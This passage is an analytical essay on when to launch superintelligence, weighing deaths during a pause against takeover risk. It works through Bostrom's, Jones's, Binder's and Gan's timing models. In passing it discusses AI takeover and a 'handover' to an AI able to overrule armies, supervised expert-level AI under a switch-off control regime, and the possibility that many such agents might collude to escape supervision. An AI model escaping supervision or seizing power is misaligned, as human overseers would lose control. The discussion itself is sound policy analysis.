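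- Richer societies may spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them. But the economic model behind this argument treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the greatest dangers may come from new technologies.
- People may settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Engineered diseases and hostile AI could spread between planets.

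These are good criticisms, but they don't cover AI. A government of the kind described in *AGI and Lock-in* would have the means and motive to prevent wars, engineered plagues and rival AI systems. The stability that would preserve its values would also keep later risks low. Barnett's worry about washing out and Thorstad's worry about later centuries are therefore much weaker if AI can make institutions that stable, but they remain serious if it can't. But if only AI can end the dangerous period, a pause also prolongs it.

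Reducing risk now can be worthwhile even if people aren't confident that the danger will end. By Thorstad's own figures, if the risk fell to 0.01 percent per century after two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would be worth 160 centuries. Even a 10 percent chance of that drop would make the cut worth 16 centuries.

### Betting on tiny probabilities

Acting on a 10 percent chance is ordinary, but expected value treats chances that seem absurdly small in the same way. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that any sure benefit, however large, is worth less than a minute chance of a sufficiently vast one. Suppose someone can either save all eight billion people now alive or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10^23 good lives. The gamble is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, so expected value favours it, even though everyone now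 alive would die and the gamble would almost certainly create no lives.

Many people take this as proof that something is wrong with expected value, but it is hard to say what. Most would swap a certainty of saving a million lives for a 99 percent chance of saving ten million. If they keep swapping, each time multiplying the number of lives by ten and reducing the chance by one percent of its current level, the chance falls to one in a trillion after about 2,750 swaps. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse one of the swaps, even though each looks about as good as the one before.

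Tarsney suggests a rough test of how much a decision depends on tiny probabilities. The test is to leave out the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and see how large that probability must be before the other option looks better. For the charity with $1 million, he thinks it could be as little as one in 10^18. With more optimistic assumptions, it could be one in 100 million or more.

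That charity's chance of making a difference is tiny partly because it pays for such a small share of the work. A pause agreed by the main AI powers could change the risk far more. According to Longterm Wiki, Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the existential risk from AI this century at one in ten. If he is right and a pause would remove a tenth of that risk, it would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people buy insurance against smaller risks than that.

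The whole chain of events that leads to a vast future is less likely than any single step in it, but its probability needn't be tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause has a 1 percent chance of preventing a bad takeover, the takeover's effects would have had a 50 percent chance of lasting, later risks have a 10 percent chance of becoming very low, and civilization then has a 20 percent chance of settling space. The chance of all four is one in 10,000, close to an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, a risk most Americans wear seat belts to reduce.

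Someone who thinks AI is much safer will get a different answer. Barnett considers extinction caused by AI very unlikely and doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. In the comments on his essay, Grilo puts the chance of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years at one in ten million. If a pause removed all of that risk, a billion-year future would still justify waiting 100 years by the break-even formula, but the argument would then depend on a very small probability. However, Grilo's estimate covers only extinction, and the future could also become worthless while humans were still alive.

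A short pause can be justified without assuming an astronomical future. By the same formula, a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point is justified if a successful civilization would last just 1,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has already lasted about 300,000 years. Barnett would still reject the delay, because hundreds of millions of people now alive could die during those ten years.

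## What people alive now would lose by waiting

Barnett's case for accelerating AI rests mainly on the people who would die during a delay. The argument has four steps:

1. About 62 million people die each year.
2. Advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths.
3. Delaying AI would postpone this by as long as the delay lasts.
4. So each year of delay costs most of 62 million lives.

### The number of deaths

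Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, or 620 million in ten years, may be slightly too low. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, which Our World in Data keeps up to date, give 63 million for 2025 and expect the yearly number to keep rising as the world's population ages. Even at 70 million a year, 700 million people would die in a decade, fewer than the "nearly a billion" who Barnett says would die of disease and age-related decline during a ten-year delay. At the present rate, a billion deaths would take about sixteen years. Barnett's argument is almost as strong with the smaller number.

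Bostrom assumes that medicine guided by superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year. Among 8.2 billion people, 4 to 7 million would still die each year, so each year of delay would mean about 56 to 59 million more deaths.

To save that many, medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year (more than 188,000 a week, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*). But demographers have long estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, because most people who die of it are old and would soon die of something else. Cures for particular diseases would be very valuable, but on their own they would mostly postpone deaths by a few years.

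### Health, wealth and safety

People would also miss out on better health while they are alive. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as addiction, depression and schizophrenia. Many of them won't die of these conditions, so counting only deaths leaves out most of the benefit they would get from a cure.

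The economic gains could be large too, especially in poor countries. In a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. An economy growing at that rate would be six times as large after ten years, compared with 1.6 times at 5 percent. But Amodei offers this as a goal rather than a forecast, and growth helps people only if they receive some of it. If AI makes human labour nearly worthless, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, output could rise sharply while many people's incomes fell.

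Superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers. Bostrom thinks an aligned system could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. He warns that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping more people make such weapons. A pause at that point would leave people facing those dangers without the protection a more capable system might provide.

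### How soon would AI save lives?

Amodei's essay contains the best-known forecast of rapid medical progress. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. Many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very skeptical that even they could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones.

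The forecast starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei thought could come as early as 2026. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). In a video for investors that November, he said that in less than ten years AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved problems (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*, 2026). The German politician Karl Lauterbach and some doctors called his timeline for cancer impossible (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026).

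So far, AI has helped most with the early stages of drug development and with paperwork. Mion reports that Claude has discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* that scientists using Claude Code shrank the components of a cancer therapy by 70 percent and increased cell activity tenfold. Some AI-designed drugs have also reached patients in trials. In 2025 researchers published a twelve-week trial of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. But the trial had only 71 patients, too few to establish how well the drug works.

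No drug discovered by AI had reached the market when Transformer reviewed the field in 2026. Amodei had just called it a fair criticism that AI companies "haven't yet delivered" on their promises to benefit the world. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Google's drug-design spinout Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November but has not yet started a human trial. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says AI is already helping his company, but gradually.

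#### Data and experiments

Greater intelligence may not remove the main obstacles. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded partly because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and storing them in a standard form. Nothing similar exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. To find out why a tumour stops responding to a drug, researchers would like to watch its cells change inside the body, but measuring a cell's contents usually kills it. Transformer concludes that even a superintelligence would have to wait for cells to divide and for people to fall ill.

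Amodei accepts that biology needs experiments, but disagrees with critics who think of AI as only analysing existing data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that invents measuring techniques and directs experiments through robots or human assistants. This is a good answer to the complaint that the data are poor, because better experiments would produce better data. It is less convincing for experiments that are inherently slow. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers have no practical way to measure primate lifespans at scale.

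#### Clinical trials

A new drug typically spends about seven years in human testing. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Charlie Guthmann estimates that even if sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, it wouldn't much change the drugs people take until the early 2040s.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge trials to distinguish its effect from chance. A trial of a drug with ten times the effect would need about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks they should have taken about two.

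The vaccines were unusually quick to test because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infection rates within months. A trial of whether a cancer drug keeps patients in remission for five years takes at least five years, however good the drug is. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, makes this point in Transformer's article. Researchers could shorten such trials by measuring an early sign of success, such as a protein in the blood, but they would first need evidence from trials at the present speed that the sign predicts survival.

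#### Manufacturing and access

Companies also have to manufacture a drug and get it to patients. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of this, because people generally use effective drugs once they exist. But many people still die early of conditions that doctors know how to prevent or treat. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) puts the mean age at death in 2023 at 80.9 for women in high-income countries and 38.0 for women in sub-Saharan Africa. Part of the gap exists because African populations are younger, but much of it reflects poverty and poor health care. Cures that reached only rich countries would not affect most of the world's deaths.

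#### Do slow cures make delay less costly?

Slow cures would come too late for many people who are dying now, but they don't by themselves make a delay less harmful. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and its treatments reach patients fifteen years later. A ten-year delay would move the treatments from 2045 to 2055. People who would die before 2045 would die either way, so the lives lost to the delay would be those of people who died between 2045 and 2055. More people would probably die in that decade than in the next ten years, because the number of deaths is rising. The loss would be smaller if ordinary medicine could prevent some of those deaths by then, or if researchers could use the delay to develop and test treatments without superintelligence.

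### Which benefits need superintelligence?

Some of the largest gains in health don't require AI. *Global Health 2050*, a report cited by the GBD collaborators, concluded that targeted health spending could halve the chance of dying before 70 by the middle of the century. Guthmann thinks a competent AI model with good vision and full knowledge of the medical literature would be enough for basic care in poor countries.

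Developing new drugs for particular diseases probably requires something closer to Amodei's virtual biologist. That standard is demanding, but many copies of a system working in parallel could meet it by doing what excellent human scientists do. Reversing ageing may take more, although nobody knows whether it requires abilities far beyond human scientists' or mainly decades of good experiments.

None of these medical benefits requires a handover, since an obedient AI could design the treatments. Preventing war is a harder case because governments might ignore good advice. An AI that could overrule them might save more lives, but it would need the power to overrule every army, which would amount to a handover.

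#### A decade of controlled AI

One proposal is meant to get many of the benefits without the greatest dangers. Developers would wait about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI. Until then, they would use closely supervised systems, at or slightly below the level of top human experts, to work on medicine and on making later systems safe. People would keep the power to switch these systems off.

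Expert-level systems could prevent many of the deaths that a delay would cause. Suppose, with invented dates, that without a delay superintelligence would arrive in 2030, design a set of treatments that year and get them to patients by 2040. Under the proposal, superintelligence would arrive ten years later, but expert-level systems might design the same treatments by 2033, and patients would get them in 2043. The treatments would then be three years late instead of ten, and the lives lost to the delay would fall from 620 million to about 190 million. If expert-level systems could never find those treatments, patients would still wait the full ten extra years.

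Barnett's case against a commenter's similar idea, speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down language models, also applies here. He replied in March 2026 that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general-purpose agents able to do many kinds of human work. He argued that medical progress depends on the wider economy. For example, more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have led to widespread MRI scanners, because they needed large plants for liquefying helium. He also thinks the same general abilities make AIs both useful and dangerous, so we "can't eliminate the danger without making them less useful."

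This is a strong objection to relying on specialized tools. It is weaker against the ten-year proposal, which would allow general-purpose agents but limit their ability and independence. Those limits would make the agents less useful, but they might reduce the danger more. A million copies of an AI with the skill of an excellent chemist could do a great deal of good, and human chemists could still check their work. Checking would be much harder if the AI's reasoning were beyond any human. Barnett's MRI example also suggests that the need to build new factories and supply chains would slow superintelligence down, which would narrow its lead over expert-level systems. He could reply that superintelligence would build them much faster.

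The proposal still carries risks. A million expert-level agents might work together to escape supervision, and a developer might secretly build something stronger.

Bostrom doubts that systems short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and time to spread. The same obstacles would slow the first treatments from a superintelligence. He adds that a breakthrough against ageing before superintelligence arrived would greatly reduce what people alive now lose by waiting. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting fifty years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

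### Is slowing a cure a form of killing?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had people not kept it from existing, "a form of murder".

Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. Someone who buys a yacht instead of malaria nets lets children die, but few would call that person a murderer. An AI company that slows down its own research is in a similar position. Slowing down may be wrong, perhaps very wrong, but the company would be failing to save people from disease rather than killing them.

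Andreessen's charge is more plausible against a pause that a government forces on every company than against a voluntary one. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done something close to killing, even though the water caused the death. Similarly, sick people can reasonably complain if officials stop researchers who are willing and able to help them.

But stopping a rescue can be justified when the rescue endangers other people. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver who could save five people only by running over someone trapped on the road. The driver has to let the five die, and a passer-by who blocked the road wouldn't have murdered them. With AI, death is only a possibility and the people in danger include those who would benefit, but most of them haven't agreed to the risk. A pause would resemble holding back the lifeguard if the risk were negligible,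 but would be closer to blocking the road if it were high. Calling a pause murder assumes that the risk is low, which is one of the main things in dispute.

The distinction between killing and letting die also counts against acceleration. If a launch had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, its expected toll would be 82 million people, more than die in a year from all causes. Those deaths would be killings by a system that its makers chose to release. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die should therefore require a larger benefit from the launch than a simple comparison of deaths would suggest.

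Many utilitarians think a death from a preventable disease is as bad as a death caused by AI. For them, the 62 million deaths a year count in full against a pause, even though nobody intended them.

Some people who might benefit from faster AI would still choose to wait. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her saying that she will wait a little longer for a cure, even if it means losing her fertility, so that people can approach the new technology more carefully. The delay doesn't wrong her, because she accepts it, but she can't accept it on behalf of a patient with six months to live.

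## Models of the best time to launch superintelligence

Pierson's decision to wait a little longer makes sense if the extra time would make the launch safer. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how long people alive today should want to wait if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives.

He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. Someone with severe heart disease has a small risk of dying on any one day, but the risk adds up, and they may have only months to live. A bypass operation could kill them today or give them many more years in better health. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. In this comparison the patient is everyone alive, because ageing will kill them all if nothing else does. Unlike an operation, which risks the life of one consenting patient, a failed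 launch could kill billions of people who never agreed to it.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model allows only two choices, launching immediately or never launching. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.
2. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at a healthy young adult's, about 0.07 percent, so people live another 1,400 years on average.
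3. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Call its probability x.
4. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means that x is below about 97 percent.

The limit depends on how much life a launch would add. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom said in reply to comments on the forum LessWrong that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that launching can lengthen people's lives even at quite high levels of risk.

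Only death counts as failure in this model. If AI systems took over the world but kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years, the launch would count as a success. Bostrom notes that the tolerable probability of launching a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97 percent, perhaps 100 percent, because such a system might not kill everyone. A worthless future wouldn't matter either, provided it began after everyone now alive had died.

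The model also leaves out fates worse than death, which one LessWrong commenter considered a typical result of nearly succeeding at alignment. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a present year is good, the limit would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

### How long to wait

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's timing model has four inputs:

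- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.
- p0 is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, so that after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105.

If the launch happens after t years, a person's expected remaining life is:

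E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt)) / m1

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest at:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If this comes out at zero or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The expression in square brackets is then about 1.07. Dividing its logarithm, 0.071, by 0.105 gives about 0.67 years, or eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the result is 9.4 years.

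In both cases the launch happens when the risk reaches (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), which is 18.6 percent. At that point, waiting another year would make success about two percentage points more likely, but each person would have about a 2 percent chance of dying in the meantime and missing a launch that would have worked. An 18.6 percent risk to 8.2 billion people means about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

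The best delay varies with the starting risk and the speed of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
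| 99% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, a slip that a commenter found by recalculating it.)

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting barely reduces the risk. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, a year's delay removes only half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. In the model, the best choice is therefore to launch immediately, despite a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch, because there is soon little risk left to remove. If the risk halves every year, it falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent in four years. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest delay the formula gives is just under ten years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

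In this model, people who repeated the calculation every year would get the same launch date each time, because the risk keeps falling while the level of risk at which it is best to launch stays the same. One commenter had worried that they would always decide to wait a few more years.

### How much the exact date matters

In some cases, missing the ideal launch date barely reduces life expectancy. With a starting risk of 20 percent, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal eight months adds less than a year. A commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 percent. They could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. So people who care mainly about themselves but a little about their descendants could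 favour a much longer delay than Bostrom's formula gives.

The best delay depends more on how long people would live after a successful launch than on how quickly cures would reach them. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay would grow from eight months to about 11 years if a successful launch gave people 60 more years of life rather than 1,400. If treatments took fifteen years to reach patients after the launch, the best delay would still be less than ten months.

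Better medicine before the launch would greatly change the best delay. If it cut the yearly death rate by 90 percent, the best delay would be about 24 years. A commenter complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. The criticism is fair because his results depend so much on the present death rate.

### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

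Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years people have now are worth 18. With discounting, a successful launch makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. The limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97 to 44 percent.

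Better lives after the launch are a reason to launch sooner, but not necessarily immediately. With discounting at 3 percent and risk falling by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately if the risk were above 34 percent. A short wait would improve the chance of getting that life by more than it would increase the chance of dying first. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch earlier, because impatient people don't want to postpone the better life.

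Aversion to risk favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics to value twice the remaining life at about 1.7 times as much, which makes refusing the flip the better choice.

The table adds these complications one at a time, with risk falling by 10 percent a year:

| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
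|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years |
| And aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These changes are modest except when safety barely improves, when they can be huge. If a 50 percent risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, discounting alone changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 142 years, by which time almost everyone the model counts would be dead. In Bostrom's later models, safety progress can speed up once researchers have a finished system to study, and the best choice at that stage is usually a pause of months or a few years.

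### What is wealth worth in risk?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a fixed yearly chance of ending humanity. People choose how many years to use it before switching it off for good.

Jones's rule is to keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, divided by yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the first ratio is now about 6. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the second ratio is 10, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

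How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| Gamma | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
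| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the second ratio is only 5. People already value a year of life more highly than that, so they should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases. Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration. The number of people and the length of the future cancel out in his model, because later generations would inherit both the wealth and the risk.

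In Jones's model, gamma measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If gamma is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a limited risk. With gamma at 2, present American life is worth 6 units of well-being, and unlimited wealth could raise that to at most 7. People should therefore refuse any gamble for unlimited wealth that has more than a one-in-seven chance of killing everyone. With gamma at 3, the limit is one in thirteen.

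Jones makes an exception for technology that helps people live longer. Someone who is already rich gets little from another million dollars, but an extra year of healthy life may be worth as much as the year before. This explains most of the gap between his thresholds of a few percent and Bostrom's 97 percent. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends much more on a cure for ageing than on economic growth. Bostrom also considers lives that are twice or ten times as good after the launch. Most of that improvement would have to come from something other than money, because with gamma at 2, unlimited wealth would make present American life only a sixth better.

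### Binder's rule for humanity's survival

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a timing model that considers humanity's survival rather than individual lifespans. As Bostrom summarizes it, the model compares the background risk that accumulates every year with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch equals the yearly background risk. Before then, waiting raises the chance of success by more than it lowers the chance of surviving until the launch.

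If the background risk is b and the launch risk falls at rate r, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches:

b / (b + r)

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else destroys humanity, and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. Humanity should then launch when the launch risk reaches about 0.9 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, the wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

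The two formulas are almost the same. Replacing b with the death rate of 2.5 percent gives a threshold of 19 percent, close to Bostrom's 18.6 percent. The disagreement between eight months and 29 years therefore comes almost entirely from whether the loss risked by waiting is the death of individuals or the extinction of humanity.

Binder's rule can also give a launch date for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. If there were no background risk, and waiting only lost one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe each year, then a launch risk that started at 20 percent and fell by 10 percent a year would make the best delay about 175 years. By then, almost all the risk would be gone. The ten million years in the astronomical waste argument is much longer because it is a break-even delay, not the best one. If safety progress stopped earlier, there would be no reason to wait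 any longer.

A government concerned with its own survival may want to launch earlier than is best for humanity. If it sees a 1 percent chance each year that war will destroy it, and thinks superintelligence would protect it, then under the formula it should launch once the risk falls to about 9 percent. A safety technique that cut the risk from 15 to 5 percent could then lead it to launch immediately, even though humanity as a whole would be better off waiting.

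Bostrom warns that the impersonal analysis he left for later "might never get done", and his 2026 paper was still at version 1.0 in August. On his website he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong copy he calls this only "plausible".

### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

All these dates depend on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems and research on safety. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of permanently losing control will stay below about 1 percent, and that no stage of development will come more than twelve months late, since a longer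 delay might let a rival catch up.

Gan takes the numbers from judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from an AI that can automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Without any protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety. The company has at most 30 months in total, so if safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

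Gan's solution is for the company to work only on safety at first and then follow the usual path of development. Since computing power doubles every six months, the company can later follow it with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

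These figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them. But unlike Bostrom's simpler models, Gan's includes the danger that systems already in use can cause a catastrophe before the final launch. During a pause, the company builds nothing more dangerous, but the existing systems can still do harm.

### The 97 percent objection

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of failure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A LessWrong commenter used this to argue against the now-or-never model. In the commenter's example, a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so launching is the better choice under the model. The commenter expects nearly everyone to find this horrible.

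The commenter adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because it has a 97 percent chance of leaving nobody to rebuild, whereas the certain killing would leave about 250 million people.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. It isn't meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable, and his later models include other considerations. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the statistics are the same. Although a lottery would give everyone an equal chance, it would lead to very unequal outcomes, which some people care about.

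Bostrom's first reply answers the charge that he endorses a 97 percent risk, but the commenter pointed out that the timing models can also recommend launching at high risk. If a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the basic model recommends launching when the risk reaches 32 percent. The equivalent deal would kill about 2.6 billion people. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is a weaker defence for a company that knowingly takes such a risk. Bostrom's point about inequality is correct, but it favours the gamble only because everyone would die together if it failed.

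The objection shows that higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch, but not that every risk is unacceptable. Societies allow cars and vaccines, even though both are certain to kill some people, because the benefits to everyone else are large.

Other commenters objected that the models leave out too much. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that measuring years of life doesn't capture these wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have them, but said that caring about one's children favours a later launch while caring about one's parents favours an earlier one. He also said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

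Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose an alchemist in 1500 had found a potion with a 10 percent chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of killing them all. People following the now-or-never model would have used it, and almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

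## Whether waiting yields better successors or postpones the same gamble

If Habryka's alchemist had locked his potion away for a century, it would have been just as deadly unless somebody had learned something about it in the meantime. In the timing models of Bostrom and Binder, people do learn, and the risk keeps falling towards zero as they wait. With an AI successor, part of the risk may never go away.

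### The risk floor

Let p0 be the chance that a successor put in charge today would be a bad one, meaning that it would kill people or create a worthless future. Let f be the risk floor, the part of that chance that no amount of waiting removes. If waiting removes the rest at a steady rate r, the risk after t years is:

p(t) = f + (p0 − f) × e^(−rt)

Waiting can therefore lower the risk by at most p0 − f, the starting risk minus the floor. If the risk starts at 20 percent and the floor is 5 percent, waiting can lower it by up to 15 percentage points. If the floor is 19.9 percent, people who wait fifty years will face almost the same gamble as at the start, and many of them will have died in the meantime.

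For people who care only about their own lives, a higher floor, meaning more risk that waiting cannot remove, is a reason to launch sooner. The table adds this floor to Bostrom's basic formula, assuming that the starting risk is 50 percent and that the removable part falls by 10 percent a year.

| Risk floor | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 10% | 8.3 years | 27% |
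| 20% | 6.7 years | 35% |
| 30% | 4.2 years | 43% |
| 40% | launch now | 50% |

The floor matters less to someone who cares about humanity's survival. Under Binder's rule, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 38 years without a floor and 27 years with a floor of 40 percent. Immediate launch is best only when waiting could remove less than about half a percentage point of risk.

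Nobody knows how much risk of a worthless future would remain however long people waited, and the amount probably depends on how they build the successor. Developers now train a system first and investigate its values afterwards. A method that let them choose a system's values directly might leave much less risk, so inventing one could be worth more than decades of improving the present method.

### What extra time could buy

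Whether waiting leads to a better successor depends on what people need to learn or build, and on whether they can do it before more advanced systems exist.

Better methods for shaping an AI's values depend mainly on research effort. Two hundred researchers might learn in five years most of what a hundred would learn in ten, but checking whether a system's goals stay stable over five years of use would still take about five years. The researchers would also need access to advanced systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If some flaws appear only in systems more capable than today's, a pause now would lower the risk only so far until somebody built those systems.

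Learning which systems are conscious may depend less on access to advanced AI. The best evidence comes from humans and other animals, and scientists can study their brains now. More money would pay for more experiments, but might not produce the theory needed to interpret them. An advanced AI could help with the research, but its reports about its own feelings could still be poor evidence, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. If no experiment can settle which systems are conscious, a successor launched in 2100 might be as likely to feel nothing as one launched today. People could still use the wait to build a successor whose consciousness is less in doubt, such as one that closely copies the human brain.

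Institutions need calendar time more than anything else. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and it took another 18 years and the Cuban missile crisis to get a treaty banning atmospheric tests. A larger team of diplomats probably couldn't have produced one in 1946. But institutions can also get worse with time. A government that would have managed a handover well may lose power before it happens.

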